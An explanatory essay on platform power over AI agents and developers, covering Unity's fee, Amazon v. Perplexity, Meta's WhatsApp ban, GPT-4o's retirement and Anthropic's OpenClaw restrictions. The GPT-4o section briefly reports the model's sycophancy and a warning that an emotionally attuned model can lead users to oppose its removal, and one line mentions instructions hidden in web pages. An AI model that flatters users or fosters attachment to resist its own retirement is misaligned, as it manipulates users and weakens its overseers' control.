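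*Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (2018), by Jens Foerderer and colleagues, followed 6,620 apps and found the opposite effect after Google launched Google Photos in 2015. Google's entry made photography apps 9.6 per cent more likely to release a major update than similar apps in other categories. The launch had probably drawn users' attention to photography apps in general, since the evidence fitted that explanation better than a race among developers to keep up with Google. Larger developers with several kinds of apps benefited most.

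The two findings are compatible. A developer who expects Google to copy her app is like a seller who expects Amazon to stock her bestseller. But if her app does something Google Photos doesn't, she may find new customers among its users. A developer's response may also depend on whether she has other apps to fall back on. Neither study measured developers' profits, and a developer can release more updates while earning less.

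### Unity's ten days

Unity sells a game engine, the software that handles a game's graphics, movement and physics, so that a studio doesn't have to write its own. By the company's own count, about 70 per cent of the top mobile games used it. Studios paid a yearly subscription for each person working with it, and small studios used it free.

On 12 September 2023 Unity announced a "Runtime Fee" for each new installation of a game. It would start on 1 January 2024 and cover games already on sale. Studios on the Pro plan would owe it once a game had earned $1 million in a year and passed a million installations. They would pay 15 cents for each of the first 100,000 installations in a month, and less for each one after that.

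Suppose a free game on this plan earned $1.2 million a year from advertising and had a million new installations every month. The studio would owe $60,000 a month, or $720,000 a year, which is 60 per cent of its revenue. For a studio that sold the same number of copies at $20 each, the same fee would be about 0.3 per cent of revenue. The fee therefore put the most pressure on cheap and free games, and the studio behind a free game could not recover it by raising prices because its players paid nothing.

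This was an almost pure case of hold-up, because studios had spent years building games with Unity and couldn't move a finished game to another engine without rebuilding much of it. Many also felt cheated, because Unity had promised in 2019 that developers could keep the terms that came with their version of the engine, but later removed that promise.

Developers threatened to stop using Unity for future games. Mega Crit, the studio behind Slay the Spire, said it would move its next game to another engine, despite the work it had already done, unless Unity withdrew the fee completely. More than a dozen mobile studios switched off Unity's advertising services in their games. This hurt Unity immediately, because it earned more from those services than from the engine. Re-Logic, the maker of Terraria, gave $100,000 each to two open-source alternatives.

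Unity apologised on 17 September and changed the fee on the 22nd. Existing games would owe nothing unless their makers moved them to a new version of the engine, due in 2024, and developers could again keep the terms of the version they used. Studios on the free plan would pay no fee. For the rest, Unity capped it at 2.5 per cent of revenue, so the studio in the example would owe at most $30,000 a year, and only if it upgraded. Unity's chief executive, John Riccitiello, left in October.

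Apple announced a per-installation fee in Europe four months after Unity announced its own, and Apple's lasted more than two and a half years. The main difference was that Unity supplied a tool, while Apple supplied access to people. Players don't know or care which engine a game uses, so a studio could switch to Unreal, which belongs to Epic, or Godot, which is free and open source, and keep its audience. Developers who left the App Store would lose their iPhone customers, however good the other phones were.

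Unity's customers could also withhold something valuable without closing their own businesses. The mobile studios switched from Unity's advertising services to other companies' and kept selling their games. The only comparable thing an iPhone developer can withdraw is her app, and she loses more than Apple does if she withdraws it.

Timing probably helped as well. Unity's fee affected thousands of studios on the same date, and each could work out what it would lose. Apple had charged 30 per cent from the beginning, so developers had built their businesses around it and had no sudden loss to organise against. They eventually formed the Coalition for App Fairness, which Epic and Spotify helped to found, but it has mostly worked by lobbying.

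A user who can take her records to another agent is in roughly the same position as a studio that uses Unity. If the company that controls her phone's platform decides which agents can reach her, she and her agent's provider are closer to the position of App Store developers.

Unity cancelled the fee for games on 12 September 2024, exactly a year after announcing it. Its new chief executive, Matt Bromberg, said the company could not pursue its mission in conflict with its customers. He doubled the free plan's revenue limit to $200,000, but raised the price of the Pro plan by 8 per cent and of the plan for the largest studios by 25 per cent. Most studios stayed and paid the higher prices. Mega Crit had already moved to the Godot engine, and used it for Slay the Spire 2, released in 2026.

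## Which agents may enter: Amazon against Perplexity, and rival assistants on WhatsApp

A shop or messaging service can block a personal agent even when the user wants to use it. Unity could charge studios for its engine, but it could not keep their games from players in this way. An agent that cannot open a user's Amazon account cannot reorder coffee or return shoes there, however good its model is. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, a start-up whose agent shopped in customers' accounts. A few weeks earlier, Meta had announced that it would bar rival AI assistants from WhatsApp.

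### How Comet shops

Perplexity's agent, which the courts call the Assistant, is an optional part of Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the Assistant works.

Suppose a customer logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant for the cheapest printer paper that will arrive by Friday. Her browser loads Amazon's page, just as it would if she were shopping by hand. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which choose the next step, such as searching for paper or opening a product, and send it back as an instruction. The Assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which loads another page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats. Only her browser exchanges data with Amazon throughout this process.

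Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. Amazon wanted Comet to disclose the Assistant in the user-agent string, a line of text a browser sends with each request to identify itself. Perplexity declined because Amazon could have used that disclosure to block the Assistant. Amazon then tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, and went to court when neither kept Comet out.

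### Amazon's complaint

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Amazon's best argument is that agents should identify themselves, because a shop that knows an agent is at work can watch for the mistakes agents make and slow down software that loads pages faster than any person could. Perplexity replied that its agent acts no differently from a person with a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Identification could also hurt users even if Amazon let their agents in, because a shop that knows which customers compare prices by machine can show them different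 offers. A law could require agents to identify themselves and shops to admit them unless the shops had a good reason to refuse, but Amazon was asking only for the first requirement.

Amazon also raised security concerns. An agent in a customer's account can read her address and use her stored card, and strangers can hide instructions in the pages it reads. The appeals judges later found that Amazon had submitted limited evidence of this danger, though the danger itself could still be large.

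Finally, Amazon argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or product, which would spoil the shopping experience. Amazon's practice of selling places in its search results somewhat weakens this argument. The judges thought that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame it rather than Amazon.

Judge Maxine Chesney considered the case close but sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, even if customers had given theirs, and ordered it to keep the Assistant out of their accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that two appeals judges suspended her order about a week later, so customers could keep using the Assistant during the appeal.

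### Who enters the shop?

On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion rests on the word "whoever" in the law, which punishes whoever intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person, which includes a company but not the Assistant, because the Assistant is only a tool. In the judges' view, the customer uses this tool to access Amazon, and Perplexity does not access Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

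The judges also doubted that Congress had intended to make it a crime for customers to shop with an AI browser. That could follow from a ruling for Amazon, because if Perplexity had broken in, its users had helped it. The same words in the law define both a crime and a ground for a civil suit, and courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

Amazon had reason to expect a different result. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court ruled against a company that let people manage several social-media accounts in one place. Users had given the company permission to use their Facebook accounts, but the court held that this was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop, as Amazon had told Perplexity.

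Smith distinguished the two cases by how the software worked. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges in 2016 had mainly discussed authorisation and had assumed that Power Ventures itself was accessing Facebook. In 2022, a lower court had made a distinction closer to Smith's in a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data from Facebook users.

| Case | What the software did | Whose computers contacted the site | Outcome under the federal hacking law |
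|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures, 2016 | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | The company's | Company liable |
| BrandTotal, 2022 | Collected data Meta had already sent to users | The users' | Company not liable for the extension |
| Perplexity, 2026 | Browsed and bought in users' Amazon accounts | The users' | Company probably not liable |

This distinction matters a good deal to Meta, even though the customer gives the same permission wherever the software runs. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so its requests to a shop presumably come from Meta's computers. Wilson Sonsini advises agent companies to avoid that kind of direct connection. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also blocked Muse by September. If Meta tried to get round the block, it could not count on the ruling that helped Perplexity.

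Civil-liberties groups welcomed the decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief in the case, called it a "win for user control" that would also help journalists and researchers who study platforms. The digital-rights group EFF, whose description of Comet the judges adopted, says large companies too often use the hacking law to bully makers of helpful tools.

### What the ruling leaves open

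The judges ruled only on access through this tool, under two hacking laws and on the evidence so far, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out that a company with more control over its agent might still be liable. The judges also did not have to decide whether the customers' permission would have been enough if Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon.

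On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. In its petition, Amazon called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then went back to the trial court, where it says that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something the company told the appeals judges. If the contradiction concerns how the Assistant communicates with Amazon, it could undermine the fact that Smith's reasoning depends on.

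Amazon can also bring claims unrelated to hacking. For example, it could argue that Perplexity interferes with its servers, persuades customers to break their contracts or circumvents its technical protections. Ropes & Gray cite a similar dispute in which hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, won in the Ninth Circuit under the hacking law in 2022. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

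A contract claim against Perplexity may be harder. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that the clauses on agents in Amazon's Conditions of Use address the people who use or allow an agent, not outside companies, so any breach would be the customer's. The appeals judges added in a footnote that their ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms for users.

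Amazon might therefore close the account of a customer who lets the Assistant shop for her. She would lose her order history and perhaps her Prime membership, which may be worth more to her than the agent. The ruling protects her from a legal theory that could have made her a criminal, but it also treats her as responsible for the visit. Amazon would presumably prefer suing Perplexity to punishing its own customers.

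Even lawyers who dislike broad hacking laws disagree about the ruling. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes it for replacing a bad precedent with a better one. Eric Goldman, a law professor who adds his own comments to the article, is less certain. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets, even though, as he reads the facts, the brokers operated the software. He expects courts to look for a point at which an agent's provider does so much that it becomes the responsible party, but nobody yet knows where that point is. He also thinks website owners need to be able to keep out hostile software but tend to claim more control than they need.

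### When does blocking pay?

Amazon is still free to block agents by technical means, if it can find a method that works on Comet. Whether blocking them benefits Amazon depends on how its customers respond.

Amazon earns $4.50 in commission and about $3 in advertising on the $30 kitchen gadget from its marketplace. If it breaks even on delivery and agents ignore advertisements, Amazon earns $450 by admitting the agents of 100 customers who each want the gadget. It earns about $750 by blocking the agents if all 100 customers then shop by hand, but some may buy from another shop that lets their agents in.

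| Customers who leave after the block | Amazon's income |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | $750 |
| 20 of 100 | $600 |
| 40 of 100 | $450 |
| 50 of 100 | $375 |

On these figures, Amazon gains from blocking agents unless at least 40 per cent of the agents' users would leave Amazon rather than shop there themselves. Probably few people are that attached to an agent yet. The threshold would be lower if advertising had some influence on agents. It might, since agents in Microsoft's experiments tended to take the first offer they received.

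Amazon can also keep customers by offering its own agent. It already had a shopping assistant, Rufus, when it sued Perplexity. Shahidi and colleagues would call Rufus a bowling-shoe agent, because Amazon lends it to the customer while she is in its store. Rufus may find the right printer paper faster than Comet would, but Amazon has no obvious reason to let it show her a lower price at Walmart.

### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rivals

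Comet could enter Amazon's store without Amazon's cooperation because it used the customer's browser. An assistant on WhatsApp has to go through the WhatsApp for Business API, an interface that Meta operates to connect businesses' systems to WhatsApp. An airline can use it to answer passengers, and an AI company could use it to offer an assistant that people messaged like any other contact. Users could reach ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke this way, according to Teresa Ribera, the European commissioner in charge of competition, in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

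On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp. Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* says the new terms barred AI providers when AI was their main product. An online travel agent could presumably keep a chatbot that answered questions about bookings, because its main business is travel, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026, leaving Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

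Meta said that the assistants strained its systems and that their makers did not need WhatsApp to reach people. The second point is partly right, since anyone with a smartphone can install ChatGPT, but the ban could still weaken a user's position. Suppose Meta AI is worth 100 to a woman who arranges most of her life on WhatsApp. A free rival is worth 60 to her as a WhatsApp contact but only 30 as a separate app, because she would have to copy messages back and forth. While the rival is on WhatsApp, Meta can charge her at most 40 before she switches. Once the rival leaves, Meta can charge her up to 70, although neither assistant has changed. If Meta AI stays free, Meta could instead show her more advertising or lower her usage limit without losing her to the rival.

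### A fee in place of a ban

The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and told Meta in February that it was considering an emergency order. On 4 March, Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Ribera considered the fee too high for rivals to sustain, and the Commission provisionally concluded that it had the same effect as the ban.

Even a modest-looking fee can do this. Suppose Meta charged 5 cents per reply and a typical user received 200 replies a month. A rival would owe Meta €10 a month for that user, which is half of a €20 subscription and more than it could hope to earn from most free users. Meta AI could easily pay the same fee, because the money would only move from one part of Meta to another. Apple's 27 per cent commission on links had a similar effect on app developers.

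Meta has a reasonable complaint about free access. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta told the Associated Press the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. WhatsApp costs money to run, and an assistant that chats all day uses it more heavily than a hairdresser confirming appointments. But this is an argument for a fee that covers the cost of the messages. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's claims about technical pressure, rivals' need for WhatsApp and the fee restoring meaningful access.

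### What the authorities ordered

In December 2025, before the ban took effect, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while it investigated. Brazil's authority issued a similar order in January. The Commission initially left Italy out of its own case but later added it to align the case with Italy's action, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

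On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives the reasons. WhatsApp appears to have held a dominant position among messaging apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. After opening WhatsApp's interface to other companies, Meta appears to have abused that position by refusing access to its competitors. Small firms could still challenge large ones in the assistant market, and the harm might be impossible to repair by the time the investigation ended.

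These findings are provisional, and Meta said it would appeal. To issue an interim order, the Commission needs only an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* counts only one earlier order since the power began in 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover and add penalties for each day of delay.

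The order requires little engineering work from Meta, which, as Ribera pointed out, only had to go back to what it had been doing until January. That made a quick order easier to justify than one that required a new product. The order also did not favour European firms, since half of the companies that complained were American.

Rivals had still lost about five months, from mid-January to mid-June, except any willing to pay the fee after March. This was very quick for competition law; Amazon's sellers will have waited three and a half years for their trial. But the AI industry moves faster than retail, and a small company that depended on WhatsApp for most of its users could have run out of money by June.

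In July the Commission also required Google, under the Digital Markets Act, to give competing assistants the same access to Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, has. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes. An assistant that can't do what Gemini can on an Android phone is at a disadvantage even if every shop and messaging service allows it.

Brazil may soon have broader rules of its own. *PL das big techs* (Magalhães, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Chamber of Deputies had passed a bill on the economic conduct of large technology companies. The Senate still has to consider it.

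### Permission to try and a duty to admit

Perplexity and WhatsApp's rival assistants can both reach users again, but their legal positions are quite different.

| | Comet on Amazon | Rival assistants on WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | The customer's own browser | An interface that Meta runs |
| How the company tried to keep agents out | A letter, technical blocks and a lawsuit | New contract terms, then a fee |
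| Legal question | Who accesses Amazon's computers? | Did Meta abuse a dominant position? |
| Result so far | No injunction against Perplexity | Free access under an interim order |
| What the company can still do | Block the agent, enforce its terms, bring other claims | Appeal, or win the main investigation |

The Ninth Circuit protected the customer's choice of agent by refusing to treat Perplexity as a hacker, but it did not require Amazon to admit any agent. If Amazon finds a reliable way to recognise Comet, Perplexity cannot use the ruling to stop Amazon from blocking it. American antitrust law would probably not help Perplexity much either, since it seldom requires a company to deal with its competitors.

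The Commission gave rival assistants a right to enter WhatsApp on stated terms, which Perplexity does not have with Amazon. It could do this because Meta owns both the channel and a competing assistant, and because the channel appears to be dominant. A florist would not meet these conditions, and there is little reason to require it to admit agents. Amazon is a harder case because it is much more powerful than a florist and has its own assistant. But under the hacking law, the judges had no occasion to consider whether Amazon was using its store to protect that assistant.

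The European order also makes it easier for users to switch assistants. If ChatGPT gets worse, a user can message Luzia in the same app. But every assistant she can reach this way still depends on Meta's interface, and the order expires when the Commission finishes its investigation, or in June 2029 at the latest.

### After the agent is inside

Perplexity responded to the August ruling by promising to keep fighting for people's right "to choose whatever AI they want", according to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. But a customer who chooses Comet still depends on Perplexity for every step its Assistant takes. Without instructions from Perplexity's servers, the Assistant cannot search for printer paper, and Comet is an ordinary browser. Perplexity can change the model that writes those instructions. It also receives images of the pages the Assistant needs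 to read, which may include the customer's past orders.

The judges treated the Assistant as the user's tool, which is probably right under a hacking law. But it is an unusual tool, because Perplexity decides where it clicks. If it orders the wrong product or breaks a rule in Amazon's terms that the user has never read, the user is the one who could lose an account.

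## When the AI provider changes the model or the terms: GPT-4o and OpenClaw

Even an agent that every shop accepts still depends on the company that provides its model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI used an update to replace GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. Eight months later Anthropic invoked its licence terms and told subscribers that their flat-rate plans would no longer cover OpenClaw, a third-party agent program. Customers protested in both cases and both companies gave way, though OpenAI's reversal lasted only six months.

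### GPT-4o comes back

GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI asked the old model to write its own eulogy. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

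Within 24 hours, OpenAI reversed its decision to remove GPT-4o, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). People on the free plan had to use GPT-5 or leave.

Lai studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 13 per cent described work that depended on GPT-4o, and 27 per cent described an emotional bond with it. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were almost twice as likely as the rest to mention users' rights (28 per cent against 15), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The link with rights is less surprising than it looks, because complaining about choice is already close to talking about rights. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

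Few of these people wrote about moving to another company. Lai thinks this is because they saw GPT-4o as a particular companion that existed only on OpenAI's servers. One user believed that their companion, Rui, was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. A rival chatbot, however good at everything else, is a poor alternative for someone who wants Rui, so these users could only protest to OpenAI.

### The second removal

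Subscribers had GPT-4o back, but OpenAI still decided when they could talk to it, including during the conversations that mattered most to people who valued it as a confidant. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had asked for. It also said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

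An outside estimate in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* puts that 0.1 per cent at roughly 800,000 people. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers could choose a model, so the percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity. If, for example, one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice.

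OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in its announcement, but it had reason to worry about this model. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter people and agree with them too readily. When it described GPT-5's safety, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. In November a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

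*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares the psychological safety of several GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If that happened with GPT-4o, the protest is weak evidence that the model was good for the protesters, but still good evidence that they depended on it. On Emerson's account, that dependence gave OpenAI its power. A company can also use the idea of unhealthy attachment to dismiss any complaint. In Wu's study, 13 per cent of the posts that made a specific demand objected to how others portrayed GPT-4o's users, for example as addicted or delusional.

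### Louder protest, no reversal

Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, up to the end of March 2026, a much larger sample than Lai's. Posting peaked around the February retirement, exceeding the previous August's peak, but OpenAI still went ahead with the retirement.

Of the posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3 per cent were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. The most common demand was for OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions, slightly ahead of the demand to keep the model available. Very few posts asked for ways to preserve old models or use them independently, for example by making GPT-4o downloadable, which would have put it beyond OpenAI's reach for good. (Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to classify the posts, and has so far checked only part of its work against a human's.)

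Neither study can show how many people left, because someone who quietly moved to another company's model had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. But the figures may help explain why OpenAI could hold out. Wu's 6,270 accounts over eight months amount to less than 1 per cent of the estimated 800,000 daily users. If all 800,000 had paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a month, and most of the posts gave it no reason to expect a loss anywhere near that size. In August, by contrast, it had removed the model for everyone at once, before anyone knew how many subscribers would put up with GPT-5.

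The protesters won about six more months with GPT-4o and some influence over its successors. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users who had followed the company's advice and switched to GPT-5.1 had to switch again.

A determined user could still reach a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to a model and pay for each use. But it would not have been quite the same model, because on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that matched the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the most recent one left dates from November 2024. Large organisations have an easier time with such changes, because OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets them turn on selected older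 models for a limited period while they adapt.

### An agent at home with a rented model

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that can run agents around the clock on a person's own computer. Its users control more of their agent themselves. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026.

Suppose a man messages his agent on Telegram to ask it to sort last month's invoices. OpenClaw receives the message on his computer and adds his standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the tools the agent may use. It sends all this to a model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic. The model returns a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a folder. OpenClaw checks the request against his rules, opens the folder and sends the contents back to the model, which chooses the next step. Sorting the invoices may take dozens of such rounds.

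He keeps the program, the invoices and the rules, and Anthropic cannot delete his copy of OpenClaw. But Anthropic can refuse the agent's requests, which would leave the agent without a model to decide its next step. Unlike a Comet user, he can connect the agent to another company's model.

*Anthropic*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes two ways he can pay for Claude. With an API key, he pays for every token the model reads or writes. He can also reuse the login from his Claude subscription, which has a fixed monthly price. In early 2026, using the subscription was a bargain for anyone whose agent ran day and night.

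### "Outsized strain"

*Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that Anthropic first changed a setting on its servers, and OpenClaw and several similar tools suddenly stopped working with subscriptions. In mid-February, Anthropic used its terms of service to restrict subscription logins to its own products. The article also cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running by April.

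Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, announced a broader ban that took effect the next day. InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) quotes an email in which the company told customers that tools like OpenClaw "will draw from extra usage instead of from your subscription", meaning that customers would pay by the token to use them.

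Anthropic attributed the decision to limited capacity, writing that the tools put an "outsized strain on our systems", according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Cherny said the company was giving priority to customers who used its own products and its API. Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

Anthropic had a point. A company can set generous limits on a flat-rate plan because most subscribers never reach them. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* says that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage". An agent that runs all night reaches them every time, which may make the service slow or unavailable for other subscribers.

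But the same reasoning would apply to a subscriber who ran Claude Code all night, and that subscriber kept the flat rate. The new rule depended on whose program made the requests, so it also gave people a reason to leave OpenClaw for Anthropic's own tools. Amazon's sellers made a similar complaint about Prime and Amazon's warehouses. Anthropic may well have had both motives.

Affected customers could get a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts on extra usage or a full refund, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic ends Claude subscription access for OpenClaw and other third-party tools*. These terms were better than most people got in the earlier cases, but the notice was much shorter, at less than a day.

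### A heavy user's bill

An analyst at the research firm Forrester had been running OpenClaw on Anthropic's Max plan, a subscription for heavy users that costs $100 or $200 a month. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, the analyst reports metered costs of $25 to $50 a day for coding, reviewing documents and reorganising files. Over 30 days, that is $750 to $1,500.

The calculation below checks whether such a bill is plausible at the API prices that OpenClaw now lists. Suppose an agent calls the model 1,000 times a day, or about once every 86 seconds. Each call sends 50,000 tokens, of which 48,000 repeat earlier conversation and 2,000 are new, and the model writes 500 tokens in reply. Anthropic charges much less for repeated text that its servers have stored. With Claude Opus 5.5, a call costs

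48,000 × $0.20/million + 2,000 × $5/million + 500 × $20/million = $0.0296,

or about 3 cents. A thousand calls cost $29.60 a day.

| How the heavy user pays | Monthly bill |
|---|---|
| Max subscription, before 4 April | $100 or $200 |
| Metered, at the analyst's $25 to $50 a day | $750 to $1,500 |
| Metered, 1,000 calls a day to Opus 5.5 | $888 |
| Metered, 1,000 calls a day to Sonnet 5.5 | $588 |
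| Metered, 1,000 calls a day to Haiku 5.5 | About $158 |

(The Haiku figure charges the full price for repeated text, so the real bill would probably be lower. None of the metered rows includes a subscription.)

The Next Web (2026) reported increases of up to 50 times. That fits someone on the $20 plan who would now pay $1,000, although few people on that plan can have been getting $1,000 worth of use. The analyst's bill rose by 4 to 15 times. A user could avoid most of the increase by choosing a smaller model, but the agent would be less capable.

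### Anthropic retreats

In May Anthropic said it would support outside agents on its paid plans again, but charge their use to a separate monthly credit. Users who replied to the announcement called the change "gaslighting", and some claimed to be switching to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

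The separate credit was due to start on 15 June. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic announced it had begun, then suspended it two hours later. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that "nothing has changed" and that use through third-party apps still counts towards subscription limits. In April, the company had told customers that such use would no longer count towards those limits.

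Subscribers could not easily tell which rule applied to them. Three weeks after the suspension, a developer tried to connect his subscription to Pi, another open-source agent, and got a warning that he would pay per token. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, describes this in a long list of grievances.

In its documentation, OpenClaw now treats Claude subscriptions as usable again. OpenClaw sends requests through a copy of Claude Code that the user has signed in to on their own computer. Anthropic's terms let customers sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, but forbid outside developers from routing requests through a customer's plan on the customer's behalf. OpenClaw's method seems to fall between the permitted use and the forbidden one, and Anthropic may enforce its terms without notice. OpenClaw warns users that Anthropic can change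 the billing even if OpenClaw itself stays the same.

In October Anthropic added API credits to some of its plans. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, the smaller Max plan includes $100 a month and the larger $200, the same as each plan's price. This is generous to someone who builds small tools, but $100 would run the agent in the example for a little over three days. Unused credits expire at the end of the month.

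### Who could leave

OpenClaw's users could change AI providers much faster than GPT-4o's could. On the weekend of the April ban, they could sign in with another company's subscription and keep the same program, files and instructions. The blog Virtual Uncle listed OpenAI, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Z.AI as companies whose plans still worked with OpenClaw, and an OpenAI employee publicly encouraged people to switch. Users lost flat-price access to Claude, and those who switched probably spent some time adjusting their instructions to a different model. Axios found that some users were also looking at models they could run at home.

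The two groups differed mainly in what they wanted. OpenClaw users wanted a capable model at a predictable price, which several companies sold. Many of the #keep4o protesters wanted one specific model that only OpenAI had, so competition among AI companies did little to help them.

Being able to leave gives a customer bargaining power only if the provider would mind losing him. The agent in the example uses $888 worth of Opus a month at API prices. If serving it costs Anthropic half of that, a subscriber on the $100 plan costs the company $344 a month more than he pays. A company short of computing power would rather lose him. In Nash's terms, the two sides have no surplus to share at the old price. The subscriber was getting a subsidy that Anthropic could end at any time.

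Anthropic nevertheless retreated, likely in part because its heaviest users are often developers, who influence which AI company their employers pay. OpenAI aimed its free business offer at roughly those employers. Anthropic may also have had more computing power in June than in April. Nobody has published figures on how many customers left. Unity had faced a similar threat when its customers began moving future games to other engines, but those customers were profitable.

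In September, a group of Max plan subscribers also filed a class action accusing Anthropic of misleading them about what they would get for their money, according to ClawBeat's *A new class action lawsuit questions whether Anthropic broke the law* (2026).

### A business customer and a blocked commission

Anthropic had similarly cut off a business customer a year earlier. Windsurf, a coding tool, let programmers use Claude and other models. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf steered its users towards Google's Gemini and let those with their own API keys keep using Claude. It regained full access in July, after the OpenAI deal had collapsed and another company,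 Cognition, had bought it. Complaints had little to do with Anthropic's decision to restore access, since OpenAI was no longer going to own Windsurf.

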